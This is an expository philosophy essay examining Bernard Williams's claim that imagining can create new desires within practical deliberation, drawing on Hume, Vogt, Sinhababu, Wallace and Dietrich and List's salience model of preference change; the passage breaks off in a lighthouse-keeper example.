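# Imagination as a source of new desires in practical deliberation

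## Internal reasons and the desires deliberation starts from

Practical deliberation is thinking about what to do. Someone deciding whether to take a job weighs considerations for and against it and, if the thinking goes well, forms an intention. Philosophers call such considerations normative reasons and distinguish them from motivating reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) defines motivating reasons as those that answer the question of why a person did what they did. Ice on the road is a normative reason for a driver to slow down, even if the driver slowed down only to look at the view.

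The modern debate about how normative reasons depend on what a person already wants goes back to *Internal and external reasons* (1979), by the British moral philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003). Williams held that people have reasons to do only what they could come to want by thinking well, starting from their present motivations. He also held that thinking well includes imagining what things would be like, and that imagining can give a person new desires. These two claims are harder to reconcile than they seem.

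### Two readings of "has a reason"

The sentence "A has a reason to φ", where A is a person and φ stands for some action, can be read in two ways. On the internal reading, it is true only if A has some motive that φ-ing would serve. On the external reading, it can be true whatever A cares about. An internal reason is one that depends in this way on a person's motivations, and an external reason would be one that does not. Williams distinguished the two readings without assuming that both kinds of reason exist, and then argued that on the external reading the sentence is false or has no clear sense.

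Williams used the term "subjective motivational set", or S, for everything in a person that can move them to act. He was willing to use "desire" as a formal label for any member of S, but warned that the label misleads, because S also contains loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways. The contents of S do not have to be selfish. For example, a woman devoted to her sick brother has an internal reason to visit him even if she will not enjoy the visit.

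Needs are a harder case. Suppose a man needs a medicine but has no interest in his health, his indifference does not rest on a false belief, and no amount of deliberation would change it. Williams accepted that this man has no internal reason to take the medicine. He added that we can seldom know all this about anyone, and that when we insist the man has a reason, we are often guessing that at some level he does want to be well.

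### Gin, petrol and the sound deliberative route

On the crudest version of the internal reading, A has a reason to φ whenever A has a desire that φ-ing would satisfy, or that A believes it would satisfy. Williams used an example to show the problem with letting belief be enough. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle of petrol in front of him is gin. The question is whether he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it.

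If the man drinks the petrol, believing it is gin, his desire and his belief explain his action in the same way as they would if the bottle held gin. Yet it would be very odd to tell him that he has a reason to drink petrol, and Williams held that he has none. Williams proposed that a desire gives no reason for an action if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think that the action would serve it. The man's case fits either description. We can say that he wants to drink what is in this bottle, which he wants only because of his mistake, or that he wants gin, a desire that doesn't depend on the mistake but that drinking from the bottle won't satisfy.

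So a person can think they have an internal reason when they have none, or have one without knowing it, because they are ignorant of some fact or of some element in their own S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) concludes that the drinker has an internal reason *not* to drink because he would want to put the glass down if he learned what was in it, even though he feels no reluctance at the moment.

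Williams (1995) later put the condition more exactly in *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame*, writing that A has a reason to φ only if A could reach the conclusion to φ by a "sound deliberative route" from the motivations A already has. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, glosses sound deliberation as valid and fully imaginative thinking that starts from beliefs cleared of mistakes. Williams's condition is necessary for having a reason, but it leaves open whether every desire that passes the test supplies one.

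### Final and instrumental desires

The motivations in S include instrumental desires, which are for things wanted because they serve another desire, and final desires, which are for things wanted for their own sake. *Are External Reasons Impossible?* (Cohon 1986) quotes an example of the difference from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. A man who is asked why he exercises will answer that he wants to keep his health. If asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can give no further answer. Hume concluded that the chain must end somewhere, because it is impossible for everything to be wanted for the sake of something else.

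Cohon adds that the desires at the end of the chain need not be grand or reached by reasoning. Someone plays a record because they like it, or tries a new dish to find out how it tastes. These desires "just happened", but they still supply internal reasons. Williams therefore does not require every element of S to come from reasoning, because his condition applies only to the route from S to the action.

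### What deliberation can do besides finding means

If deliberation only found means to given ends, it could produce only instrumental desires. Williams called this picture the "sub-Humean model" because he thought Hume's own views were more complicated, and he rejected it as too simple. He also denied that discovering a means is by itself practical reasoning. Discovering that a train goes to Leeds, for example, only establishes a fact about trains. Practical reasoning begins when a traveller concludes that she has reason to take that train because it is the most convenient or cheapest way to her destination. Her other motivations, such as her dislike of changing trains or her wish to save money, help determine that conclusion.

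Williams listed other forms of deliberation. One is fitting desires together by ordering them in time. For example, a man who wants to see both his aunt and a film on Saturday can work out that he has to visit her first. Another is deciding which of two desires matters more when they cannot both be met. Williams said that this does not require measuring them on a single scale. A person torn between loyalty to a friend and a promise to an employer may conclude that the friend comes first without making any such measurement.

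The last item on Williams's list, and the most interesting here, is finding what he called a constitutive solution. Someone who wants entertainment this evening may still have to decide what would be entertaining. If they decide to go dancing, the dancing is what the entertaining evening will consist in, whereas taking a train to Leeds only causes one's arrival there. They began with a vague desire and now have a definite one, for something they may not have thought of an hour earlier. But the new desire depends on the old one, and would have nothing to support it if they stopped wanting entertainment and had no other motive for dancing.

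### The argument against external reasons

Williams's example of an external claim comes from Henry James's story "Owen Wingrave". Owen's family insists that he join the army as a matter of family pride, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and deliberating from his S would not lead him to enlist. If his family knew this and still maintained that there is a reason for him to join, what would they be claiming?

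The argument that they could not be claiming anything true goes roughly as follows.

1. If something is a reason for an action, it must be possible for someone to act for that reason, and the reason would then help to explain what they did.
2. Nothing explains an intentional action except something that motivates the person to do it.
3. An external reason is supposed to hold independently of anyone's motivations. So the mere truth of "there is a reason for Owen to join" could never explain his joining.
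4. Something psychological has to supply the link, and the obvious candidate is belief. If Owen came to believe that family honour was a reason to enlist, he would acquire a motivation to enlist.
5. It matters how he acquires it. His family's rhetoric might sweep him into both the belief and the motivation, but that would not show that they had been right. The defender of external reasons needs Owen to gain the motivation because he comes to believe the claim, and to believe it because he is considering the matter correctly.
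6. The external claim therefore amounts to this, or at least implies it: if Owen deliberated rationally, he would come to have a motivation to join, whatever motivations he had at the start.
7. But deliberation has to proceed from some motivation, and by hypothesis Owen has none that leads towards the army. If there were a rational path from his present motivations to the new one, he would have had an internal reason all along.

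Williams concluded that clearly external claims are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else, such as that things would be better if Owen joined. He considered the possibility that a rational person is disposed to do whatever they believe there is reason to do, so that the belief alone would motivate Owen. He replied that this only postpones the difficulty, because it does not explain what Owen would be believing when he believed that there was a reason.

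Internalism allows for reasons that everyone shares. Immanuel Kant thought that anyone who deliberated correctly would recognise the demands of morality, whatever their S contained. Williams treated this as a limiting case of internalism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A reason that everyone could reach from any starting point would still be one that each person could reach from their own. The thesis is harder to accept in other cases. In *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, Brunero recalls Williams's example of a husband who treats his wife badly and has no motivation from which he could reason his way to treating her better. Williams had to grant that this man has no reason to be nicer to her. On Williams's view, we can still accurately call him cruel or selfish, but being cruel or selfish does not make him irrational.

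### Where the argument is open to attack

Cohon mainly objects to the claim that only something that motivates can explain an intentional action. In everyday speech, "something that motivates" means whatever inner cause led the person to act, and on that meaning the claim is hard to deny. But the argument needs it to mean an element of S that the action serves, which is far more disputable. She describes a man who packs his lunch, as he does every evening, although he knows he will be eating in a restaurant the next day and has failed to make the connection. He acts intentionally and we can explain what he does, yet packing the lunch serves nothing he wants. The example counts against the premise as Williams worded it, but I doubt it helps his opponents much. Cohon herself grants that they still have to find cases in which a motive arises independently of S *and* the person is plainly acting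 rationally.

Put more plainly, the packed lunch damages the premise without supplying a single external reason.

Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, explain the more general thought behind the premise. Internalists find it puzzling how reasoning could produce a new intention without some existing motivation to work on. Externalists answer that people change their beliefs in response to evidence without a prior desire to do so, and ask why intentions should not respond to reasons in the same way.

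Finlay records a different objection that several of Williams's critics have raised. Even if every motivation requires a desire, it does not follow that the person had that desire before they began to deliberate. Deliberation might itself produce a new desire that does not derive from any earlier one, and this could then move them to act. The objection is awkward because Williams had already said much the same about imagination. Finlay takes this as one of several signs that the usual reconstruction misrepresents Williams's argument.

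Finlay reads Williams as making a conceptual claim, that to believe something is a reason for you to act just is to believe that it explains why you would act if you deliberated soundly. Others, including the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, have taken the thesis to be a substantive claim about which reasons people have. Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, argues against the substantive reading because it would have people inspect their own motivations whenever they asked what to do, a habit Williams criticised elsewhere. The matter is unsettled, and Brunero judges that few philosophers who claim to understand Williams's argument are convinced by it. All these readings share the condition that there be a route from present motivations to action.

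If deliberation must start from the motivations a person already has, how can it produce a new final desire? It can produce an instrumental desire because the desire for the end carries over to the means. A final desire cannot arise this way, since the person does not want the thing for the sake of anything else.

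## Williams's claim that imagining can add and remove desires

Williams's answer to that question takes up only a few lines of *Internal and external reasons*. After listing forms of deliberation, he adds that deliberating can also remove desires, sometimes by exposing a false belief. More subtly, he says, someone may think they have reason to promote some development only because they have not imagined well enough what it would be like. Thinking alone or at someone else's prompting, they get a more concrete sense of it and stop wanting it. Conversely, he writes, "the imagination can create new possibilities and new desires." Williams remarks that this matters for politics as well as for individual action, and concludes that we should not think of S as "statically given".

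Because deliberation changes S, an observer with a complete list of a man's current desires and the relevant facts couldn't work out his reasons just by asking what would satisfy those desires. The observer would also have to know what the man would come to want, or stop wanting, if he thought about it.

Williams's claim that imagining can add desires somewhat complicates his rule that an internal reason needs an appropriate element in the agent's motivational set, S. Suppose a woman would want to join a choir if she pictured it, but she has never pictured it. If she has an internal reason to join, the appropriate element can't be a desire to join, which she doesn't have yet. It must be something else in her S from which imagining could lead her to that desire. Whether the desire is really new depends partly on what that element is.

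### Losing a desire and gaining one

Suppose a man wants, for its own sake, his fishing village to become a lively resort. He knows that in other villages on the coast that became resorts, the bars close at three in the morning and half the houses stand empty from October to May. When a neighbour gets him to picture all this in his own village, he loses his enthusiasm. He has learned no new fact, which is why Williams calls this kind of case subtler than the discovery of a false belief. But Williams also writes that such a person "may think he has reason" to promote the development, which suggests that he was wrong to think so. A desire based on too sketchy an idea of its object seems to fail to provide reasons, much as the petrol drinker's desire did.

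This is a case of the kind Williams describes only if the desire disappears. He allowed that people can have a reason to do something and a stronger reason not to do it. If the man still wanted the resort but wanted his sleep more, he would still have a reason to promote the resort, but it would be weaker than his reason not to.

The woman in the choir example is a retired accountant who has never thought about choirs. A friend describes the moment in a rehearsal when four parts, each rather dull alone, suddenly fit together. She imagines standing in the middle of that sound and finds that she wants to be there. She has not corrected a mistake, because she had no false beliefs about choirs, and people do not go wrong merely by failing to want something they have never considered.

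Imagination can correct an error when it adds a desire, and it can remove a desire without correcting any error. If the accountant had avoided choirs because she wrongly expected to be bored, her new desire would come partly from correcting that mistake. Vogt (2026), in *Deliberative Imagination*, describes a person with toothache who shudders when she imagines going to the dentist. She can reliably tell from the shudder that she won't enjoy the visit, but she should not infer that she is better off staying at home. If the shudder removed her wish to go, she would lose a good desire even though she had imagined the visit accurately.

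More importantly, the two cases need different explanations. To explain how the villager lost his desire, we need only say what it rested on and how that support failed. To explain the accountant's desire, we have to say what produced it. Losing a desire doesn't threaten Williams's argument against external reasons, but gaining one might, because the argument relied on the claim that deliberation needs a motivation to start from.

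The passage supports the claim about losing desires better than the claim about gaining them. Williams explains that a person can lose a desire by getting a more concrete sense of what would be involved, and he implies that the person had no good reason before. He only asserts that imagination can add desires, introducing the point with "just as, positively" and giving no example. He doesn't say that the new desires supply reasons, but he plainly meant to include them. Later in the essay he says that rational processes can give rise to new motivations, and that his account of deliberation has already shown this. He also considers the objection that the account lets imagination "extend or restrict" S. He accepts the description but denies that it is a problem, because he thinks that it is unclear how far deliberation can reach and that a theory of practical reasoning should preserve this unclarity.

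Williams's treatment of persuasion by others is similarly uneven. He accepts that it can help a person imagine an outcome, but he gives no weight to the rhetoric of Owen Wingrave's family. These positions are compatible if persuasion counts only when it helps someone better understand what they are considering. In Owen's case, a more concrete sense of army life would probably have strengthened his dislike of it.

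### What kind of imagining Williams needs

Imagining here means representing in some detail what a situation would be like, which is more than supposing that it holds. An engineer can suppose that a dam has failed and calculate how high the water will rise downstream without picturing the flooded homes. Her calculation may well give her a new instrumental desire, perhaps to build a wall, because she learns from it what would protect the people she already wants to protect. Williams's villager needed more than this kind of reasoning, because he could already have listed the consequences of a resort, and listing them had not changed his desire.

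Imagining also differs from believing and from desiring. Vogt notes that to believe something is to take it to be true, whereas people can imagine things whether or not they take them to be true. People often imagine what they hope for or fear, but they can also imagine something they feel indifferent to, or are unsure they would like. The difference from desiring matters for Williams because if imagining a thing already involved wanting it, imagination could not explain where a desire came from.

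Imagining depends on belief in one respect. Someone who pictures how a friend feels about a quarrel and then learns more about the friend's attitude should revise the picture. Vogt concludes that imagining used for decisions should respond to evidence, like the beliefs it draws on. She divides such imagining into three kinds.

Diagnostic imagination is an attempt to understand the situation one is in. After a day of rain, a woman imagines that there are frogs on her dark patio and steps out carefully. A man who wonders whether he owes an apology imagines how his remark came across. In both cases the imagining can change what the person wants to do, but largely in the way a new belief would. The woman wants to step carefully because she imagines frogs on the patio and already wanted not to tread on them.

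Imaginative anticipation is the mental rehearsal of something a person expects to do. A man walking towards the stairs pictures the climb. Someone who has to break bad news to friends runs through the conversation several times. He pays special attention to the possibility that one friend, who has a heart condition, will need medical help, because he most needs to be ready for that, even if it is unlikely. Vogt stresses that rehearsal aims at more than accuracy, because it can make a person better able to go through with a decision. It can also lead a person to abandon a decision, as when the man pictures himself exhausted halfway up the stairs and turns back to the lift. He may be giving up only a plan, though, since he can still want to reach the seventh floor as much as before.

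An imagination test comes closest to what Williams describes. In such a test, someone pictures an option to find out whether they would like it, where "liking" can mean enjoying the option, finding that it fits their considered values or being able to endorse it on reflection. A person with job offers in two cities pictures living and working in each. Another person imagines having told a certain lie and thinks at once that she does not want to be someone who did that. People also run these tests when they have no choice to make, such as when they wonder whether they would like to live in Paris. The villager and the accountant both run imagination tests without setting out to.

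Vogt describes three models of how an imagined scene comes to seem good or bad, and thinks that each fits some cases. On the affective feedback model, picturing the scene produces a feeling, as when someone recoils from the thought of being married to a particular person. On the valence ascription model, picturing the scene produces no feeling, so the person gathers information until they can picture it well enough to judge it. Vogt's example is a student who must take a philosophy course and has no idea whether ethics or epistemology would be more enjoyable. On the imagined valence model, the liking is part of what the person imagines, as when someone pictures herself enjoying life in Paris.

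Of these models, affective feedback best fits Williams's brief description, because the person has a real response now to what they picture. Valence ascription looks more like forming a belief about what one would enjoy, and the student could form that belief without yet wanting to take the course. Imagined valence is even further from desire. I can picture myself delighted with a life of competitive fishing without wanting any part of it. An imagined liking becomes a desire only if the person, as they are now, also responds to it in some way.

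Williams also mentions new possibilities, which one of Vogt's examples illustrates. People in antiquity who dreamt of flying could not decide to fly, but they could think about what a tool for flying might look like. Such imagining led people to tell stories and eventually to build things, and flying became an option. On a smaller scale, someone who dislikes every option they have considered may imagine one they had overlooked. They need no new final desire to do so, since the new option may be another way to get something they already wanted.

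### Reasons that depend on imagining not yet done

On Williams's view, it seems that the accountant can have a reason to join the choir before her friend describes it. If imagining is part of a sound deliberative route, she may meet his condition for having a reason while she is still indifferent to choirs.

Finlay uses this point to work out what Williams could have meant by saying that a person must be able to act for any reason they have. "Able" must cover what the person would want after more thought and imagining, since Williams allows reasons that leave us unmoved only because we have not used our imagination enough. Finlay says Williams would therefore find it too strong to require that the person, with exactly their current motivational set, would feel moved by the consideration as soon as they believed it.

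That could give people a great many reasons. A sufficiently gifted friend could probably bring the accountant to want to do hundreds of things. Williams sets a limit in the similar case of someone who is ignorant of a fact. The fact's relevance to their actions has to be "fairly close and immediate" for them to have a reason already. Otherwise we should say only that they *would* have a reason if they knew. He suspected that the line depends on whether the ignorance helps to explain what the person does. He wrote this about facts, but it extends naturally to imagining. If the accountant turns down an invitation from the choir because she has never pictured a rehearsal, it makes sense to tell her that she has a reason to accept. If she would come to want it only after years of musical education, it is more natural to say that she would have a reason then.

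A harder case is someone who can't do the imagining at all. Baize (2012), in *Bernard Williams's Internalism*, distinguishes the reasons there are for a person to do something from the reasons the person has, and takes Williams to be talking only about the second. On this reading, someone has a reason only if they are really capable of acting on it. There may be a reason for people to go up the Sears Tower for the view, but a man whose fear of heights makes this impossible does not *have* that reason. The same would apply to a man who could not picture a choir rehearsal however hard he tried. Finlay's description of sound deliberation as fully imaginative suggests instead that this man may have the reason, since what matters seems to be what he would want if his imagination were working as it should.

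Williams's wording slightly favours Baize's view. He says that the person in his example has not *exercised* his imagination enough, which suggests that the person has the imagination and has failed to use it. On this view, people with poor imaginations have fewer reasons than others. Williams might not have objected, since in a passage that Finlay quotes he says that a statement about someone's reasons is partly a statement about their psychology.

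### When imagining would destroy the reason

In the cases so far, imagining more has revealed reasons or exposed false ones. Robertson (2019), in *Reasons and Practical Possibility*, discusses two other cases, in which a person seems to have a reason that would vanish if they pictured their situation properly.

One case comes from the philosopher Elijah Millgram. Archie is so insensitive that he will upset the mourners if he goes to a funeral. That looks like a reason for him to stay away. But if he could appreciate how he would affect them, he would be sensitive enough to go without upsetting anyone, and the reason would be gone.

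The other comes from the philosopher Mark Schroeder. Nate loves successful surprise parties and can't stand unsuccessful ones. Unknown to him, his friends are waiting in the living room. He seems to have a reason to go in, but nobody can tell him what it is without spoiling it. Nate can daydream about surprise parties in general without harm. But if he forms an accurate picture of *this* party, knowing that it is there, it can no longer surprise him.

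Both cases threaten the principle that people can act for any reason they have. Robertson wants to keep the principle and first considers three defences. An internalist could deny that Archie and Nate have these reasons. This is somewhat plausible for Archie but looks arbitrary for Nate, because if he loved poker and his friends were playing it in the living room, everyone would agree that he had a reason to go in. An internalist could say instead that acting for the reason need only be *motivationally* possible, so that Archie's inability to deliberate well does not count against it. But this restriction looks invented to save the principle, and it does not help with Nate, who deliberates perfectly well. Finally, an internalist could appeal to an improved Archie, with the same motives and better judgement, who could act for the reason. Nate has no defect to remove, so this defence fails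 for him too.

Robertson's own defence starts from the observation that a single reason usually depends on several facts. Ann has a reason to take her umbrella because it is raining, because she is going out and because she would be uncomfortable if she got soaked. She can act for that reason while thinking only of the rain. Nate's reason likewise depends on both the party and the fact that he will enjoy himself. Suppose a friend truthfully tells him that he will enjoy himself if he goes into the living room, and he trusts her and goes. According to Robertson, Nate has acted for the very reason that the party gives him, although he has no idea there is a party.

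One might object that the connection is too loose, since Nate would have gone in on his friend's assurance even if the room had been empty. Robertson agrees that he would have, but points out that there would then have been no such reason for him to act on. When there is a party, it makes what the friend says true.

This seems right as far as it goes. Nate can reach his conclusion without relying on any falsehood. He wants to enjoy himself, he has good grounds for trusting his friend, and he infers that he should go in. His thinking lacks only detail, and supplying that detail would ruin the party. So if Nate has this reason, sound deliberation cannot always require a person to imagine as fully as possible. It must sometimes be enough that some sound deliberation reaches the conclusion, even if more imaginative deliberation would not.

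Finlay finds some support for this in Williams's later work. Williams assumed that anyone who deliberates has a general interest in being correctly informed, but he allowed for rare cases in which a person has a special interest in not being fully informed. Nate, who loves being surprised, is surely such a person. But Finlay thinks Williams would deny that a reason like Archie's, which exists only because someone cannot deliberate soundly, is an internal reason at all. Archie can accept that verdict more easily than Nate can, since nothing is wrong with how Nate thinks.

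### What Williams kept in his later papers

Williams returned to internal reasons in *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame* (1989), in replies to critics (1995), and in a postscript (2001). Finlay finds no retraction in any of them except on terminology. The main one came in 1995, when Williams conceded to the philosopher John McDowell that he had made too much of the word "irrational".

The 1989 paper and the 2001 postscript both repeat the original essay's claim that what counts as rational deliberation is essentially indeterminate. This indeterminacy gives imagination its scope, and *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason* traces it partly to Williams's view that imagination, not rules, guides deliberation. Williams's requirement that a person *could* reach the conclusion by a sound route also allows several outcomes. Someone who pictures one future in detail may come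 to want it, and might have wanted something else had they pictured another.

Williams's 1995 replies point slightly the other way. He insisted that a claim about someone's reasons must say something special about that person, not merely apply a general judgement to them. This limits how much better we can suppose a person's imagination to be when we ask what they would want. A desire that anybody with perfect powers of imagination would form might tell us little about the accountant in particular.

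Williams therefore kept the role of imagination, and these papers give no clear sign that he meant to widen or narrow it. But his defence of sound deliberation covers less than he claimed in the original passage. He explained why the test should correct a person's facts and reasoning without also supplying moral or prudential concerns by saying that every deliberating agent already has an interest in getting facts and reasoning right. That interest gives the villager a motive to find out what his resort would really be like, but it is much harder to see how it gives the accountant any motive to picture a choir.

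## When a desire formed by imagining is new

The puzzle for Williams is whether imagining can give someone a final desire that they did not already have in some form. The accountant's desire to join a choir is new in the sense that she did not have it before her friend described the rehearsal. A traveller's desire to catch the 9.40 to Leeds is new in that sense too, but it raises no puzzle because she already wanted to be in Leeds. Imagining also does several other things that are easy to mistake for creating a new final desire.

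### Five things imagining can do

Imagining can reveal a means. A gardener who wants to keep deer off her beans pictures them coming over the wall at dusk and realises that they would have to land beside the compost heap. She now wants to put a fence there, but only for the sake of the beans.

Imagining can make a vague end specific, as in Williams's constitutive solutions. For example, a man wants to do something for his mother's seventieth birthday. He pictures a party, which doesn't appeal to him, and then a walk along the beach where she grew up, and he settles on the walk.

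Imagining can strengthen an existing desire without creating a new one. For example, a man may have meant for years to visit his brother in Halifax. One evening he pictures his brother at the arrivals gate, greyer than he remembers him, and books a flight. He already wanted to visit, but now he wants to enough to act.

Imagining can bring out a latent desire, one that the person already holds but has never shown in thought or action. For example, a woman agrees to sell her late father's boat and sincerely says that she doesn't mind. Then she pictures a stranger painting over the name on the stern and finds that she can't go through with the sale. We would naturally say that she had wanted to keep the boat all along.

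Imagining may also produce a final desire that the person did not have before. The accountant is the obvious candidate, because she wants to stand in the middle of that sound for its own sake, and nothing in her life so far seems to have suggested that she would.

We can often tell that a desire depends on an older one by asking whether it would survive without the older one. If the gardener stopped caring about her beans, she would lose interest in the fence. If the man no longer wanted to do anything for his mother, he would have no reason to plan the walk (unless he had come to want it for itself in the meantime). This test doesn't separate the accountant from the woman with the boat, though. Both want something for its own sake, both were sincerely indifferent to it an hour earlier, and both changed because they pictured it. We say that one had the desire all along and the other acquired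 it mainly because we know who owned the boat.

### Hume on particular and general ideas

David Hume thought that picturing something makes such a difference because our passions, by which he meant desires and emotions, grow more violent as our ideas of good and evil grow more vivid. In *Of the influence of the imagination on the passions*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that a pleasure we know affects us more than one we admit is greater but know nothing about, because we can form a particular and definite idea of the first but think of the second only as pleasure in general. A general idea is obscure, according to Hume, because the mind represents it by particular examples and keeps swapping one for another. Someone who thinks of "a good holiday" may drift from a beach to a mountain hut to a city square, and none of them stays in view long enough to stir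 much feeling.

His main illustration is a story from ancient Greece. Themistocles told the Athenians that he had a plan that would benefit them greatly, but he could not describe it because it depended on secrecy. They told him to explain it to Aristides, whose judgement they trusted completely. The plan was to burn the ships of the other Greek states, which lay together in a nearby harbour, and so make Athens the ruler of the sea. Aristides reported that no plan could be more advantageous or more unjust, and the Athenians unanimously rejected it.

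The historian Rollin had admired this as a rare case of a whole people putting justice above interest, but Hume saw nothing extraordinary in it. The Athenians knew the plan only as "advantageous", with no particular idea of what they would gain, so it tempted them less than the details would have. One might object that "unjust" is just as general and should have moved them just as little. Hume's answer seems to be that when people's imaginations are not engaged on either side, they decide as philosophers do in their schools, where they easily put honesty above profit. That is plausible, but the story can only illustrate his theory, because nobody described the burning fleet to the Athenians to see whether they would change their minds.

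Suppose someone had told the Athenians the details of the plan. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, retells the story and suggests that the prospect of naval supremacy would have let them picture things ancient Greeks liked to do, such as raiding coastal kingdoms. In that case, the details would have made their vague desire for advantage specific and then strengthened it. The Athenians would not have gained a new final desire, because they already liked raiding.

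Most of Hume's other examples have the same structure. He says that we may acknowledge on our own that something is valuable and still feel little until an orator excites our imagination, so the valuing comes before the imagining. A pleasure enjoyed last week draws us more than one we have almost forgotten, because the fresh memory gives force to the idea of having the pleasure again. Hume comes closest to describing a new desire when he remarks that another person's opinion, especially a passionate one, can give influence to an idea of good or evil that we would otherwise have neglected entirely. Going from no influence to some does look like the beginning of a desire, but he doesn't explain what made the idea one of good or evil for us in the first place.

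Hume also denied that a "mere fiction of the imagination" has any considerable influence on the passions. He thought that passions need the liveliness that belongs to belief. The accountant's case fits this view, since she believes that the choir exists and would accept her. But the view suggests that her daydream moves her only because she takes what she imagines to be a real prospect.

### The principle that desires come from desires

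Hume's followers have turned his view of reason into a principle about where desires come from. Wallace (2006) calls it the "desire-out, desire-in" principle in *Cómo argumentar sobre la razón práctica*, the Spanish edition of an article first published in 1990. According to this principle, whenever a process of thought produces a desire, we can trace that process back to a further desire that went into it.

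The principle is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that a desire is present whenever someone acts intentionally. There is a good argument for the weaker claim. Someone who acts intentionally has a goal. People give up a belief when they discover that the world doesn't match it, but they try to change the world when it doesn't match a goal. So having a goal can't consist only in having beliefs, and it is reasonable to call the extra ingredient a desire. Wallace accepts this argument, but points out that it doesn't show how the person came to have the desire, and in particular whether they reasoned their way to it from beliefs alone.

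Wallace also limits the principle to desires that have what he calls a rationalising explanation. His example, adapted from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, is a man named Wotan who wants to go shopping for food. Wotan wants to eat and believes there is no food in the house, and these attitudes both cause and justify his desire to shop. His empty stomach explains his hunger but doesn't justify it in the way that a premise justifies a conclusion, so the principle applies only to his desire to shop.

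This limit creates a difficulty for Williams. Suppose that picturing the choir causes a desire in the accountant the way missing lunch causes hunger. Then she has a new final desire that didn't come from an older one, which is consistent with the principle. But she hasn't reasoned her way to it, so Williams could hardly call her imagining a form of deliberation. If imagining does count as deliberation, she reached the desire by reasoning, and the principle implies that it came partly from an earlier desire. So Williams can say both that imagining is deliberation and that it produces desires that don't come from earlier ones only if the principle is false.

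The Humean position may well be false. Wallace examined several general arguments for it and judged that none succeeded. One is that, because of a supposed gap between facts and values, no one can reason from plain beliefs to a conclusion about what is desirable. Wallace replies that this assumes the point at issue, because anyone who thinks reason can produce motivation will deny that the gap exists.

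Sinhababu defends the principle differently, as a truth about human psychology rather than about every possible agent. He argues that it gives the simplest explanation of what people do and feel. On his account, a desire motivates us, makes us feel pleasure or displeasure when its object becomes more or less likely or when we picture it vividly, and draws our attention to things we associate with it. Vivid images strengthen all three effects, the feelings most of all and the motivation substantially.

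The strengthening of existing desires can explain many cases by itself. Sinhababu considers someone who wants to marry, vividly imagines being unhappily married, and becomes less inclined to pursue marriage. This looks like a counterexample to the claim that vivid images strengthen desires. He replies that the person was also averse to a marriage full of strife, and that the image strengthened this aversion more than it strengthened the wish to marry. Similarly, picturing the resort may have strengthened the villager's dislike of noise at night without weakening his wish for the resort.

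The philosopher Stephen Darwall proposed a case in which strengthening seems not to be enough. Roberta grows up comfortably in a small community, knowing little of how much people suffer elsewhere. At university she sees a film about brutally exploited workers, which shocks her, and she helps to organise a boycott of the companies responsible. Darwall thought it wrong to say that she had wanted to relieve suffering all along and that the film only showed her how. According to the review of *Humean Nature* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sinhababu replies in that later book that she had a slightly different desire, that people not suffer. We feel displeasure on learning that something is the case when we want it not to be, so this desire explains why the film upset her, whereas someone who wanted people to suffer would have enjoyed it.

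The reviewer finds this convincing and adds a similar case. Carrie, who is carefree, reads about the dangers of not saving for retirement, suddenly feels anxious, and starts to invest. The reviewer argues that she would not have felt anxious if she had not already wanted to be financially secure.

The argument from distress shows at most that Roberta had the desire while she was watching the film. If the first ten minutes had created an aversion to suffering that she never had before, she would have been just as upset in the eleventh. The aversion was probably older because, although the story doesn't mention it, Roberta had presumably winced at a neighbour's broken leg and felt sorry for a bullied classmate, as most people have. Carrie had presumably worried about a bill at some point. We believe in these latent desires because of how we suppose the two women behaved and felt on other occasions.

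The pleasure of imagining is even weaker evidence. The reviewer, who is otherwise sympathetic, thinks Sinhababu is too quick to treat how much we enjoy a daydream as a sign of how strongly we are motivated to make it real. Some people greatly enjoy daydreams about things they would never do. So even if the accountant takes great pleasure in picturing the rehearsal, her pleasure isn't enough to show that she wants to be there, let alone that she always did.

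### Dietrich and List's model of preference change

Economists usually assume that people's basic preferences never change. On this view, people may change their minds about an action when they learn what it will lead to, but not about how good the fully described outcomes are. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) let preferences change but keep a person's ranking of sets of properties fixed. They call this ranking the weighing relation. They assume that a person who compares options attends to only some of the options' properties, and they call the properties that influence the person at a given time "motivationally salient".

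Let M be the set of properties that are salient for someone at a given time. For each option, list the members of M that the option has. The person prefers option x to option y exactly when the weighing relation ranks x's list above y's. In symbols,

x ≿ᴍ y if and only if {P in M : x has P} ≥ {P in M : y has P},

where ≿ᴍ means "is at least as good as, for someone in state M" and ≥ is the weighing relation. The relation ≥ has no subscript, because it is the same whatever M contains.

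In their example, a person choosing between cakes has a weighing relation that ranks sweet and healthy together first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. When only sweetness is salient, the person prefers a sweet, unhealthy cake to a plain, healthy one. When health becomes salient too, the person prefers the plain one. The preference has reversed although the weighing relation is the same.

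Dietrich and List prove that a single weighing relation can account for all of a person's preferences if the preferences meet two conditions, given a technical assumption about which sets of properties can be salient. First, the person is indifferent between options that have the same salient properties. Second, the person's preference between two options doesn't change when further properties that neither option has become salient.

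Imagining fits naturally into this account, since picturing an option in detail is one way its properties might become salient. Dietrich and List leave open whether salience is attention, emotional response, qualitative understanding or simply awareness. But they insist that a property's becoming salient is different from learning new information, and that it cannot always be redescribed as learning. They had already argued for such non-informational changes, in a slightly different framework, in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (2009). To say that the accountant had merely learned something, we would have to suppose that she had already assigned a probability to every relevant detail of a rehearsal, but those details had never crossed her mind. Learning is also largely irreversible, whereas salience comes and goes. A man fighting an addiction to alcohol already knows what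 wine is like, but he may stay out of a bar because he predicts that the wine's appeal would become salient inside and reverse his preference.

### The lighthouse

A clerk has been offered a job as a lighthouse keeper. For simplicity, this example assigns each property a number and adds the numbers up, though the model needs only a ranking and allows the value of one property to depend on which others are salient. The clerk values the lighthouse's quiet at 3 and its higher pay at 2. Staying in his present job is worth 2 to him because the streets are familiar, so he prefers the lighthouse by 5 to 2.

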